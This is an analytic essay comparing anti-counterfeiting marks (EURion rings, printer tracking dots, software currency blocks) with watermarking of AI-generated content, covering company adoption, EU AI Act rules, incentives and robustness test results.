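Suppose a fake of the new $100 note costs $30 to make and passes 20% of the time, while a fake of the old one costs $5 and passes 60% of the time. Leaving aside the risk of prison, these are the average profits per fake:

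| Situation | Fake old note | Fake new note |
|---|---|---|
| People accept both notes at face value | $55 | –$10 |
| An extra feature halves the chance of passing a fake new note | $55 | –$20 |
| Dealers take 8% off old notes | $50 | –$10 |
| Nobody accepts old notes | –$5 | –$10 |

Adding another feature to the new note doesn't affect a counterfeiter who copies the old one. The discount on old notes costs him $5 per fake, but he goes out of business only if people refuse old notes altogether.

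A mark protects only the items that carry it, so forgers can copy the least protected kind that people still accept. A new note protects a shopkeeper who accepts nothing else, but it gives much less protection to a country where everyone accepts both old and new notes, at least until the old ones become rare enough to attract attention. The American tax on state notes and the British deadline for round coins worked by reducing acceptance of the less protected money, without making the better-protected money any harder to copy.

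Unsigned photographs are in much the same position as old notes, but they are harder to withdraw. Britain could exchange old coins for new ones. The nearest equivalent is for an archive to sign or register its old pictures, but nobody can do this for every picture on people's phones and computers.

AI watermarks fit this pattern less well, because nobody could sensibly refuse all unmarked text. An AI company can retire its older models that don't add a watermark, much as the Royal Mint retired the round pound, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

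## Marks and blocks built into printers, copiers and software

A central bank decides what goes on its notes, but it doesn't make the copiers, printers and image editors that counterfeiters use. Nearly everyone who owns one of these tools uses it lawfully. Since the 1980s, governments and central banks have persuaded many manufacturers to build in a block or a tracking mark. A block stops the machine from copying banknotes. A machine with a tracking mark can print anything, but it adds a hidden code that police can later trace to the printer.

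The tracking mark is the closest precedent for an AI watermark because a general-purpose machine puts it on everything it produces, legitimate or not. Some manufacturers adopted it, others apparently didn't, and most buyers never knew about it.

### Five small circles

In *The EURion Constellation* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out how colour copiers recognise the EURion rings, which Dennett took as his model for marking AI. The pattern has five circles, each 1 mm across, usually yellow but often green or orange, which show up best in the blue part of a colour scan. The copier picks out small rings of the right size and tests whether any five of them form the right pattern.

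*Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, a mailing-list post, describes a test in which a copier responded to the five circles on an otherwise blank sheet as if it had found money. But this protection fails for older notes without the circles and on copiers that don't check for them.

The circles replaced a weaker defence. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, explains that banknote designers had used fine patterns that looked distorted on low-resolution copies, but better copiers could reproduce them. When people began making fakes with home computers, central banks needed something that would also work in scanners, inkjet printers and image software.

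### The block in Photoshop

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial countries, authorised work on such a system in May 2000. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) developed it and called it the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The CBCDG had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36, including the European Central Bank and the issuers of the dollar, pound and yen.

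The system relies on a digital watermark in the banknote's artwork, according to Currency News. Software that contains the detector stops when it finds the watermark and shows the user a message. The American company Digimarc supplies the technology under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. The central banks gave the detector to manufacturers free of charge, according to EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004). Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) lists Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the adopters, and reports that even the programmers who built the detector into their products didn't know how it worked.

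The public learned of Photoshop's currency detector in January 2004, after a customer complained in an online forum that the new version behaved strangely with a picture of a $20 bill. Adobe had kept quiet about the detector at the central banks' request. A news report that US officials emailed under the title *Adobe & the BEP* (Cameron, 2004) describes angry customers who feared Adobe would go on to block other images, such as copyrighted or adult material. According to the same report, Microsoft said Windows did not contain the detector, while Ulead, a Taiwanese maker of image software, already blocked copies of currency.

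Adobe's Kevin Connor drafted a reply to the customers and emailed it to the Bank of Canada for approval. Foster (2004) forwarded that email as *Cat's out of the bag*. Connor wrote that a fake note was a "hot potato" and that any customer might be left holding it. He conceded that the block would stop people from scanning notes for lawful purposes, and advised them to get approved pictures from the central bank. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) reported that Jason Sheldon, a designer, couldn't open images of Bank of England notes even though he had the Bank's written permission to reproduce them.

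Photoshop's block on images of money remained despite complaints. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, a thread on Adobe's user forum, Robert Ripps describes running into it in Photoshop 2026.

### An agreement with the threat of a law

No law required Adobe to include the detector, and Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* says the company did so because the central banks asked. The CBCDG also describes adoption as voluntary, although its *Frequently Asked Questions* said some countries were considering legislation, import restrictions or government purchasing preferences for compliant products.

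Business Recorder reported that in August 2004 the ECB pressed for European Union rules requiring manufacturers and importers to build the system into computer hardware and software. The journalist Declan McCullagh had already argued, in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (2004), that such a rule would work only if users couldn't modify the software and its makers were subject to European law. Neither was generally true of open-source programs such as GIMP, a free image editor. Users could remove a detector from their own copy, and the developers might be students in California with no reason to follow EU rules.

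There seems to be no public record of the central banks asking GIMP's developers to include the detector, or of the developers refusing. The central banks may have had little reason to ask, since they wanted to keep the detector secret and GIMP's code is public.

### Yellow dots on the page

Tracking marks predate the software block. In *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (Quartz, 2017), retired Xerox researcher Peter Crean says that Fuji-Xerox, Xerox's Japanese joint venture, began adding them in the mid-1980s in response to counterfeiting in Japan. Xerox sold the same machines elsewhere with the marks included, "because the machines came with it". Other manufacturers then developed their own versions.

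The marks are yellow dots less than a millimetre across, invisible to the naked eye on white paper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, deciphered the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor printers and announced the result in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. The dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

*Secret Forensic Codes in Color Laser Printers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that the printer repeats all over the page. Fourteen of the columns can each hold a number, written in seven rows that stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If someone printed a page at 6:20, the minutes column would have dots in the rows for 16 and 4, which add up to 20. The remaining row and column contain check dots that help a decoder correct misread dots. Because the grid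 repeats, a scrap of the page may be enough to read the code, as Anzuoni explains in *Tracing Paper*, a history of the dots.

*Tracking dots in printers* (2016) uses government documents to reconstruct how police traced fake notes. From about 1993, manufacturers sent a yearly list of their codes to a Japanese trade association, which compiled them for the police. An officer scanned the note into a PC, and software named BITMAP identified the manufacturer. The officer then asked a designated person at that company to identify the machine. Dutch police admitted tracing machines from the manufacturer through the chain of sellers, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005).

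By 1998 the software had gone to 23 countries. It wasn't always enough, because some manufacturers were slow to answer. By 1997 a working group of central banks was collecting complaints about them. To identify someone from the dots, an investigator needed a manufacturer willing to read the code and a seller who knew the buyer.

### Who adopted the dots

No US law requires printer makers to add tracking dots or prevents them from stopping, as Schneier (2014) noted in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*. The companies' trade association had offered the central banks a "voluntary arrangement", but according to Quartz, some countries would have refused to import colour printers that police couldn't trace, and Crean thought the United States might have tried to block Xerox's machines too.

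EFF's *List of printers which do or do not display tracking dots* has 199 entries, nearly all for single models. It lists 136 as showing dots, 53 as not showing them, and 10 as unclear. To compile it, EFF asked the public to send in test pages and examined them under blue light or a microscope. It also used press reports and manufacturers' statements.

| Manufacturer | Dots seen | No dots seen | Unclear |
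|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 39 | 12 | 0 |
| Konica Minolta | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Toshiba | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Canon | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Xerox | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Oki | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Samsung | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All others | 39 | 0 | 2 |

Xerox had dots on all ten of its DocuColor entries but on only one of its 28 Phaser models, so even a company that openly acknowledged the practice didn't visibly use dots on every product.

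These figures don't show what share of printers sold print the dots. About 68% of the entries had them, but a model that sold a million units counts the same as one that sold a thousand, and volunteers chose many of the samples. A model without yellow dots may also carry some other mark. EFF added warnings in 2015 and 2017 that all recent colour laser printers probably include some tracking code, including the models it had listed as having no dots. Seth Schoen, who led the research, told Quartz that some manufacturers had moved to a second generation of marks that his team had never been able to detect.

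Timo Richter, Stephan Escher and two colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden studied a larger set of pages for *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to the university's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005. The team found four coding schemes, one previously unknown, with grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points, according to Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*. They also released free software that decodes the dots.

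The software can't read every page. Anzuoni, who runs a small press, tried it on pages from two Xerox printers and it found nothing, although the dots were visible under ultraviolet light on at least one of them. An outsider who finds no code therefore can't tell whether the page is unmarked or uses an unfamiliar scheme.

Inkjet printers are the clearest gap. EFF knows of no printers, other than colour lasers and similar machines, that deliberately print their serial numbers on the page. Some inkjets contain the central banks' block, according to Murdoch, so a home user might be unable to print a banknote but could print anything else without a tracking mark.

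### What partial adoption achieved

Most home counterfeiters seem to have used inkjets, which don't print the dots. Inkjets made 81% of Canadian fakes in 2004, so laser printers, presses and all other methods together made at most 19%. For the United States, the National Academies reported only a combined total for inkjet and laser fakes. Its report called inkjet the main technology that could cheaply imitate the look of a dollar. It also warned that inkjet counterfeiters might be almost impossible to track because they printed in scattered places and at irregular times.

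No source shows that counterfeiters chose inkjets, or laser printers without dots, to avoid the marks. Price is enough to explain the use of inkjets, because an inkjet was the colour printer an ordinary household was likely to own. Timing also counts against deliberate avoidance, since the dots became widely known only when Dutch and American journalists reported them in 2004, and inkjets already dominated counterfeiting in Canada by then.

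Evidence that counterfeiters avoid printers that add dots would have to come from the fakes made on laser printers. Suppose models without dots made up a quarter of the colour lasers in use but produced 60% of the laser-made fakes. That would suggest that counterfeiters were choosing them on purpose, or at least that the dots were deterring owners of the other models. Police forces may have the figures to make this comparison, but they haven't published it.

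There is also no published count of how many counterfeiters police caught using the dots. That 23 countries received the software shows that police wanted it, but not how often it led them to a printer. One reported success involved train tickets, not banknotes. Dutch railway police told a journalist in 2004 that they were using the codes against a gang of forgers.

Secrecy probably made printers' tracking dots more useful than their coverage would suggest, because a forger who doesn't know about a mark has no reason to switch to a machine without it. The dots lost that advantage when EFF published a list of models on which it had found none. AI companies that announce their watermarks, as Anthropic has, don't have this advantage.

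The block works differently, because a forger needs several tools and any of them can stop the job. Suppose someone needs a scanner, an image editor and a printer, and half of the products of each kind contain the block. A person who buys without considering the block has a one-in-eight chance of owning three tools that all lack it, but a person who knows about it can choose an unblocked product of each kind. Partial adoption can therefore stop most casual attempts while doing little against a determined counterfeiter. Murdoch also found that some minor changes to an image prevented the software from recognising a banknote.

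The block's effect is hard to find in the counterfeiting figures. Digitally made fake dollars rose between 1995 and 2005, but Photoshop had the detector for only the last two of those years. The long fall in Canadian fakes began just after the system's release, so the block is one more possible cause of it, and perhaps of Canadian counterfeiters' later shift from home printers to offset presses.

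There is better evidence that the dots and the block have lasted than that they work. The dots were more than thirty years old by 2017, and EFF thought that all colour laser printers had come to use them. When the practice started, the industry was almost entirely Japanese and negotiated through a single association, so the central banks had few companies to persuade. Customers who couldn't see the dots had no reason to prefer a competitor's printer. Photoshop's block was more visible, but it inconvenienced only the few people who worked with pictures of money.

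### Whistleblowers and ordinary users

Privacy groups object that catching a few criminals does not justify dots that identify everyone who prints in colour. EFF argues that dissidents, religious minorities, labour organisers and whistleblowers depend on anonymity, and that governments and manufacturers secretly agreed to take it away. In *Printers and Privacy*, FindLaw compares the laser printer to a modern printing press, whose output American law protects as speech. Anzuoni found the dots on most of the publisher's books and pamphlets, including an essay on political resistance in Hong Kong.

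The US Secret Service said it gained information from the dots only when someone had committed a crime. Critics pointed out that no law limited it to such cases. In 2005 a spokeswoman described the agency's work with industry as "specific and limited to the reproduction of currency", according to MyBroadband's *Secret codes in printers may allow tracking*. The agency may have intended that limit, but the DocuColor put its code on every colour page.

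European police used printer marks to investigate more than forged banknotes. By 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. A mark that appears on every page can easily be used for a purpose other than its original one. The other documents can include forged tickets, so the figure isn't evidence that police were tracing dissidents. In 2008 the EU's justice commissioner wrote that this kind of tracking might violate the right to privacy.

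The usual example of a whistleblower exposed by the dots is Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who leaked a secret report to *The Intercept* in 2017. The news site gave the government a scanned copy to confirm that it was authentic, and researchers later read a printing time of 6:20 a.m. on May 9 from the dots on the published version. TU Dresden's summary repeats reports that the dots led to her conviction. Quartz gives a different account, based on the FBI's affidavit, in which an internal audit found that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer. Investigators probably didn't need the dots, but the dots could have mattered if sixty people had printed the report or if a more careful leaker had used a printer elsewhere.

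Manufacturers could also have refused to help. In 1971 activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to newspapers. Xerox told the FBI which model had made the copies and supplied a list of customers who leased it, but its senior managers then decided not to cooperate further. The FBI never prosecuted anyone for the burglary. By the 1990s, however, the companies had designated contacts to answer police requests.

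The same objection applies less strongly to the central banks' block, because it stops a copy without recording who tried to make it. The CBCDG states that the technology can't track a user. Schneier, usually a critic of surveillance, praised it in 2004. Gene Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have told its customers about it and questioned how closely the company had been able to inspect the code.

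Customers who worried that the block would spread to other material had some reason to. Crean told Quartz that in 1994 the CIA asked Xerox about using its currency-detecting technology to stop people from copying classified documents. He offered some ideas but didn't know whether the agency used them.

Some people wanted to remove the dots for reasons other than counterfeiting. The Dresden team's software can decode a print's dots or make the print anonymous, and Richter said he developed it so that people could expose wrongdoing in companies and government without being identified.

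## Which AI producers mark their output and why others do not

Printer makers added tracking dots for decades, though no law required them and most buyers never noticed. AI companies also began marking pictures voluntarily, but most were slower to mark text. Google extended its watermark to text in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral started marking text only in 2026, when European law required it.

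### Adoption in December 2026

The last column shows whether a company had signed the provider section of the EU's code of practice on marking by 18 November 2026.

| Producer | What carries a mark | Signed the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Most of its AI text, pictures, audio and video (SynthID watermarks), and files from a growing number of tools (Content Credentials) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Pictures (Content Credentials and SynthID) and audio (SynthID). For text, ChatGPT and Codex in the EU under a rollout announced in October, and API customers who switch it on | Yes |
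| Anthropic | Text from 19 Claude models worldwide, and supported files (Content Credentials) | Yes |
| Mistral | Text and supported files, always in its Vibe app but only on request in its API | Yes |
| Meta | AI-generated media (Content Credentials) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Claude text sold through its Foundry service (Anthropic's watermark). It has committed to marking its own output through the code | Yes |
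| Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models | It has committed to marking through the code | Yes |
| Amazon | Claude text sold through its cloud service (Anthropic's watermark) | No |
| Apple | Google's detector will soon support its marks | No |
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models (SynthID) | No |
| ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices | It is adopting SynthID | No |
| SpaceX (the Grok chatbot), Midjourney, Stability AI | No commitment under the code | No |
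| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No commitment under the code, though China has its own labelling rules | No |

Google has the longest record with watermarks. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023, five weeks after several large technology companies made promises about provenance at the White House, according to PPC Land. Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025. The total, which includes output from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, had passed 180 billion by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

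Such a count can't give coverage, because it leaves out everything that other generators made without a mark.

Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It checks pictures, video and audio, but not text. The terms bar bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a journalist can check a suspicious photograph, but a social media site couldn't run every upload through the portal.

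OpenAI added signed metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, according to its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). It added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026. On 5 October it announced that eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex would carry a watermark in the EU "over the coming weeks", but it didn't say what made text eligible (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn on the text watermark in any country, but it is off by default.

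Mistral made a similar choice. On 2 December it turned marking on permanently in its Vibe app, even for other companies' models that the app hosts. In the API, marking is off by default and customers must request it on each call. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that some customers may want to apply their own marks or a third party's. People who want unmarked text can therefore switch from the app to the API and use the same model, which is displacement within a single producer.

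Anthropic's customers can't turn off its text watermark, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. The watermark applies in the app, in the API, and when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic lists 19 models with text watermarks, including six older ones on which changing the sampling settings can make the mark unreliable.

### What European law requires

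Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems in the EU, including foreign ones, to mark AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to Search Engine Journal, the marks must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically possible, given the cost and the type of content.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The later deadline covered most of the chatbots and image generators that people used over the summer, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

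The Act doesn't specify which techniques to use, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says companies that comply with the code are presumed to have met the legal duty, while others can choose a different approach. According to its text, the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act.

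Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must use at least two layers of machine-readable marking when no single technique can meet all four of the Act's requirements. For a picture, these could be a signed manifest and a watermark, so that one might remain if the other is lost. Free-form text can't carry a manifest, so a watermark is enough. The final version also softened an earlier draft's requirements for model-level marking, which matter most for open-weight models.

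Free-form text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no mark. A threshold makes sense because marks are harder to detect in short text. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, with a target of one false positive in a hundred, OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology but only about 80% of 200-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

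The exemption still covers much of the writing people might want to check, such as product reviews and social media comments. Suppose a shopping site receives 1,000 AI-written reviews, 700 of them under 200 tokens, and every AI company involved marks only what the code requires. Coverage would be 30% even though every company complied. A detector that found 80% of the marks would identify 240 of the 1,000 reviews.

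Signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn. They can do this in one of four ways:

- use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- embed a public "signpost" in the content that says which detector to use
- run a shared detector as a group
- find another solution that works about as well

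### Who has signed and who has not

By 18 November, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's provider section and 219 to its section for organisations that publish AI content. Some signed both, so the total was 266, up from about 190 at the end of July.

Few of the 103 signatories are major AI developers. They include the airline Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, and the Commission also lets companies that sell marking and detection tools sign. The prominent signatories it lists include Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the video company Synthesia.

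Non-signatories include Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, SpaceX, Midjourney, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, as well as the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The law also binds them if they supply generative AI systems in the EU, but unlike signatories, they are not presumed to comply and have to show that they do.

The list of signatories is an imperfect guide to which output carries marks. Nvidia hasn't signed, but Google described working with it to watermark video from Cosmos. OpenAI and Mistral both leave output from their APIs unmarked by default, although they have signed.

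### The cost of marking alone

Watermarking technology is cheap. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't raise the price of using a model. Google and Mistral have released text watermarking software as open source, so other companies can mark text without inventing a method. OpenAI plans to do the same.

Losing customers may cost much more. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over whether to release them. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported that some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark. These users were predicting their own behavior, and some might have stayed. OpenAI didn't release the watermark that year, although it was already adding signed metadata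 to pictures. Users can remove that metadata with a screenshot, so it may have worried them less.

Suppose two chatbot companies have 100 customers each. If only one marks its output, 20 of its customers switch to the other. If both mark, each loses only five, because the remaining unmarked tools are less convenient.

| Who marks | A's customers | B's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
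| Only A | 80 | 120 |
| Only B | 120 | 80 |
| Both | 95 | 95 |

Suppose companies A and B compete for customers. If B doesn't mark its output, A has 100 customers without marks and 80 with them. If B does mark, A has 120 without marks and 95 with them. A therefore does better without marks in either case, and so does B. But if a law makes both companies mark, each has only five fewer customers than if neither did. A company that refuses to mark first could reasonably accept a rule that also binds its competitors.

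OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern. It withheld its text watermark in 2024, supported the EU code in June 2026 and announced text marking four months later. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the watermark as the company's response to the AI Act. This doesn't prove that fear of losing users explains the earlier delay, since OpenAI also calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

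The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and marking drives away a tenth of the customers it affects. Marking only in the EU would cost 2% of worldwide revenue, less than the maximum fine of 3%, while marking everywhere would cost 10%. The comparison is rough, because lost customers cost money every year, while a fine is uncertain but could be repeated. Still, it shows why a company might mark its output only in the EU. Rijo quotes OpenAI as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

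Anthropic went further and applied its watermark worldwide, though not because it saw a commercial advantage. It says it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region, and it is still considering other approaches. A columnist wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* that the global rollout had seemed "a bit of an overreaction". For now, an American who dislikes marks can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, which puts Anthropic in the position of company A in the second row of the table. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to mark only European output, it will have a reason to use it.

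When a producer marks output only in some regions, coverage depends on where the writer lives. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 40% of the essays in two classes, one in Munich and one in Chicago, and students wrote the rest. If ChatGPT watermarks every essay it writes in Munich and a detector finds 80% of the marks, an essay with no detected mark has a 12% chance of being AI-written. In Chicago, where ChatGPT adds no watermark, the chance is still 40%. In practice neither teacher could run this test, because OpenAI has opened its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

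### Worries about quality

Some customers believe that watermarks make AI writing worse, and that belief could drive them away even if it is false. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the claim. Anthropic points to a test in which Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's published benchmark scores were similar with and without its watermark, textGrain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

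Watermarking involves a trade-off between a strong signal and varied output. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, illustrated it in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A watermark keeps each word's odds the same on average across all keys, but a company that uses one key changes those odds in any given context. In Li's example, the key raises the chance of one of two equally likely words to 70%.

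The change can be measured as a loss of entropy, or randomness. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so a watermark that shifts the odds from even to 70/30 removes 0.12 bits. Some older designs remove the whole bit, because the key and the preceding words determine the next word. Asking the same question repeatedly may then produce less varied answers. With textGrain, OpenAI limits how much entropy the watermark can remove. A lower limit keeps answers more varied but makes the watermark harder to detect.

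Li also warned that watermark settings tuned for English won't suit Chinese, so a company has to recalibrate them for different languages. The legal duty doesn't remove this work, but competitors in the EU that obey it can't advertise their text as unmarked.

### Paying for a detector

A detector mostly helps people who aren't the AI company's customers, such as teachers, editors and regulators. The company has to run it and deal with complaints about its mistakes, and a detector that works well may drive away users who hide their use of AI. Without a law requiring one, a company has little commercial reason to provide a detector for text.

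Under the code, signatories must provide detection, in principle for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users and a detector that is expensive to run can charge a reasonable fee to anyone who makes a very large number of requests. Freshfields notes that regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups must always have free, unlimited access.

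Detection errors are another drawback. At OpenAI's target rate of one false positive in a hundred, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. OpenAI said it kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Mistral has opened its detector to everyone. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports a detection rate of 91% to 95% at one false positive in a thousand, which would mean wrongly flagging about 10 of the same 10,000 essays. The detector can also flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it.

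Interoperability would make these errors more serious. If a checker runs ten companies' detectors on one human-written essay, and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one flags the essay is about 10%, assuming their errors are independent. At 0.1% each, it is about 1%. A signpost in the content that shows which one detector to use would avoid the problem. That could work for a picture, but text has much less room for a second hidden signal. Companies that share a text detector will therefore probably need stricter thresholds, which would make the detector miss more marked text.

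Sharing a detection service reduces the cost. OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao can rely on Google's portal for media that carry SynthID. Text has no comparable public service yet.

### Customers who would rather have no mark

Business customers have their own objections to marking. Axios gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy a release. This is awkward for Anthropic because media organisations can apply to use its text detector, so a reporter could learn that Claude had worked on the release without learning how much. Barnes & Thornburg advise companies to look more closely at public reports and commentary that touch on consumer safety, public health or financial developments.

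If every large AI company marks its text, a mark becomes less embarrassing, because most professional writing done with AI will carry one. The press office also gains less by switching suppliers. This works only if the duty to mark covers the suppliers the office might switch to, and the API options at OpenAI and Mistral leave a gap in that coverage.

A business that builds a writing service on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API may have to comply with Article 50(2) itself. Rijo reports that OpenAI presents its switch as a way for customers to "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations", and Anthropic tells companies that build on Claude to assess their own duties. To make marking easier, OpenAI offers businesses a tool that checks for a provenance signal.

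The duty therefore passes from a few large companies to many smaller ones, which regulators will find harder to monitor. A small writing service also faces the choice shown in the table of A and B, and its competitors may not mark their output. It has a reason to leave the watermark off unless it expects a regulator to check.

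## How AI marks get lost, removed or forged

Even if a company marks everything it produces, a checker may find no mark, because the files then pass through websites and people the company doesn't control.

### One video, eight platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its signed metadata, called Content Credentials, named OpenAI and disclosed the use of AI. They then posted the clip on eight social media platforms with the default settings, and all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to see, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI. The test used only one clip, but YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn must have known about the standard, because their owners, Google, Meta and Microsoft,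 sit on C2PA's steering committee.

A platform can also read a file's credentials at upload, label the post, and then remove the credentials, so audits of labels measure something different from the Post's test. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In its second audit, in March 2026, it used more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

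Some of these failures began with the producer. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its own meta.ai site, so other platforms had no manifest to read. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Labelling can evidently work well when the producer adds a mark and the platform reads it. But the label stays on that platform, and someone who downloads a clip and posts it elsewhere may be sharing a file with no manifest.

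Banknotes also wear with handling, but shops and banks don't remove their security threads, and central banks replace worn notes. For a picture, the nearest equivalent to replacement is recovering a lost manifest through a watermark or fingerprint, which works only if the watermark or fingerprint has survived.

### What survives ordinary handling

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this second line of defence on pictures, sound recordings and videos. They watermarked the files, altered them in 79 ways (including compression, cropping and pasting into other material), and checked whether the watermark or a fingerprint still identified them. The researchers work for a company that makes provenance software, but it developed none of the methods they compared.

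| Material | Kinds of alteration | Watermark worked | Fingerprint worked | At least one worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 35 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Sound (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 20 | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC Video-Code) | 24 | 92% | 62% | 92% |

These averages give mild compression the same weight as pasting a picture onto another photograph, so they don't estimate how often marks survive on the internet. The video test was also easier, because the checker already knew which code to look for.

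In a separate test of 25 image watermark settings, every one that met the researchers' basic standard survived compression, resizing, blur and changes in brightness. Cropping did more damage. When the researchers kept only the middle half of a picture's width and height, the decoder for TrustMark read about half the bits correctly, no better than guessing. PixelSeal's decoder read 83% correctly, and WAM's read 96%.

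Whether 83% of the bits is enough depends on what the checker already knows. PixelSeal carries a 256-bit code. An unmarked picture would match any given code in about 128 bits by chance, and in 167 or more less than once in a million tries. A checker who suspects a particular origin therefore needs only 167 correct bits, and 83% of 256 is about 212. A checker who has no particular origin in mind must read the code itself, and needs every bit. After ordinary JPEG compression, PixelSeal at its best-balanced setting passed the test for a suspected origin on every picture, but the full code could be read without error from only 32% of them.

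TrustMark adds spare bits that let the decoder correct mistakes, and at its default strength it recovered the full code from every compressed picture. But the decoder can also "correct" random noise into a valid code, and TrustMark's four versions falsely detected a code in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. Checking the result against a registry or an expected code removes most of these errors.

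In audio, changes of pitch, tempo or speed defeated both AudioSeal and Chromaprint. One version of AudioSeal kept 99.9% of its bits at telephone quality, while another did no better than chance.

Commercial detectors have also missed AI pictures that were cropped or photographed from a screen. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes a Reuters analysis in July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The broadcasters also saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture.

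Watermarks in text are the most fragile. 樊 reports that in passages of 400 tokens, OpenAI's detector found 92% of the watermarks before editing, 66% after a test program replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after it replaced 25%. Detection falls by more than the share of words changed because each score depends on a run of words. SynthID-Text, for example, scores runs of five tokens, so changing 10% of the tokens at random leaves 59% (0.9⁵) of the runs intact, and changing 25% leaves 24%.

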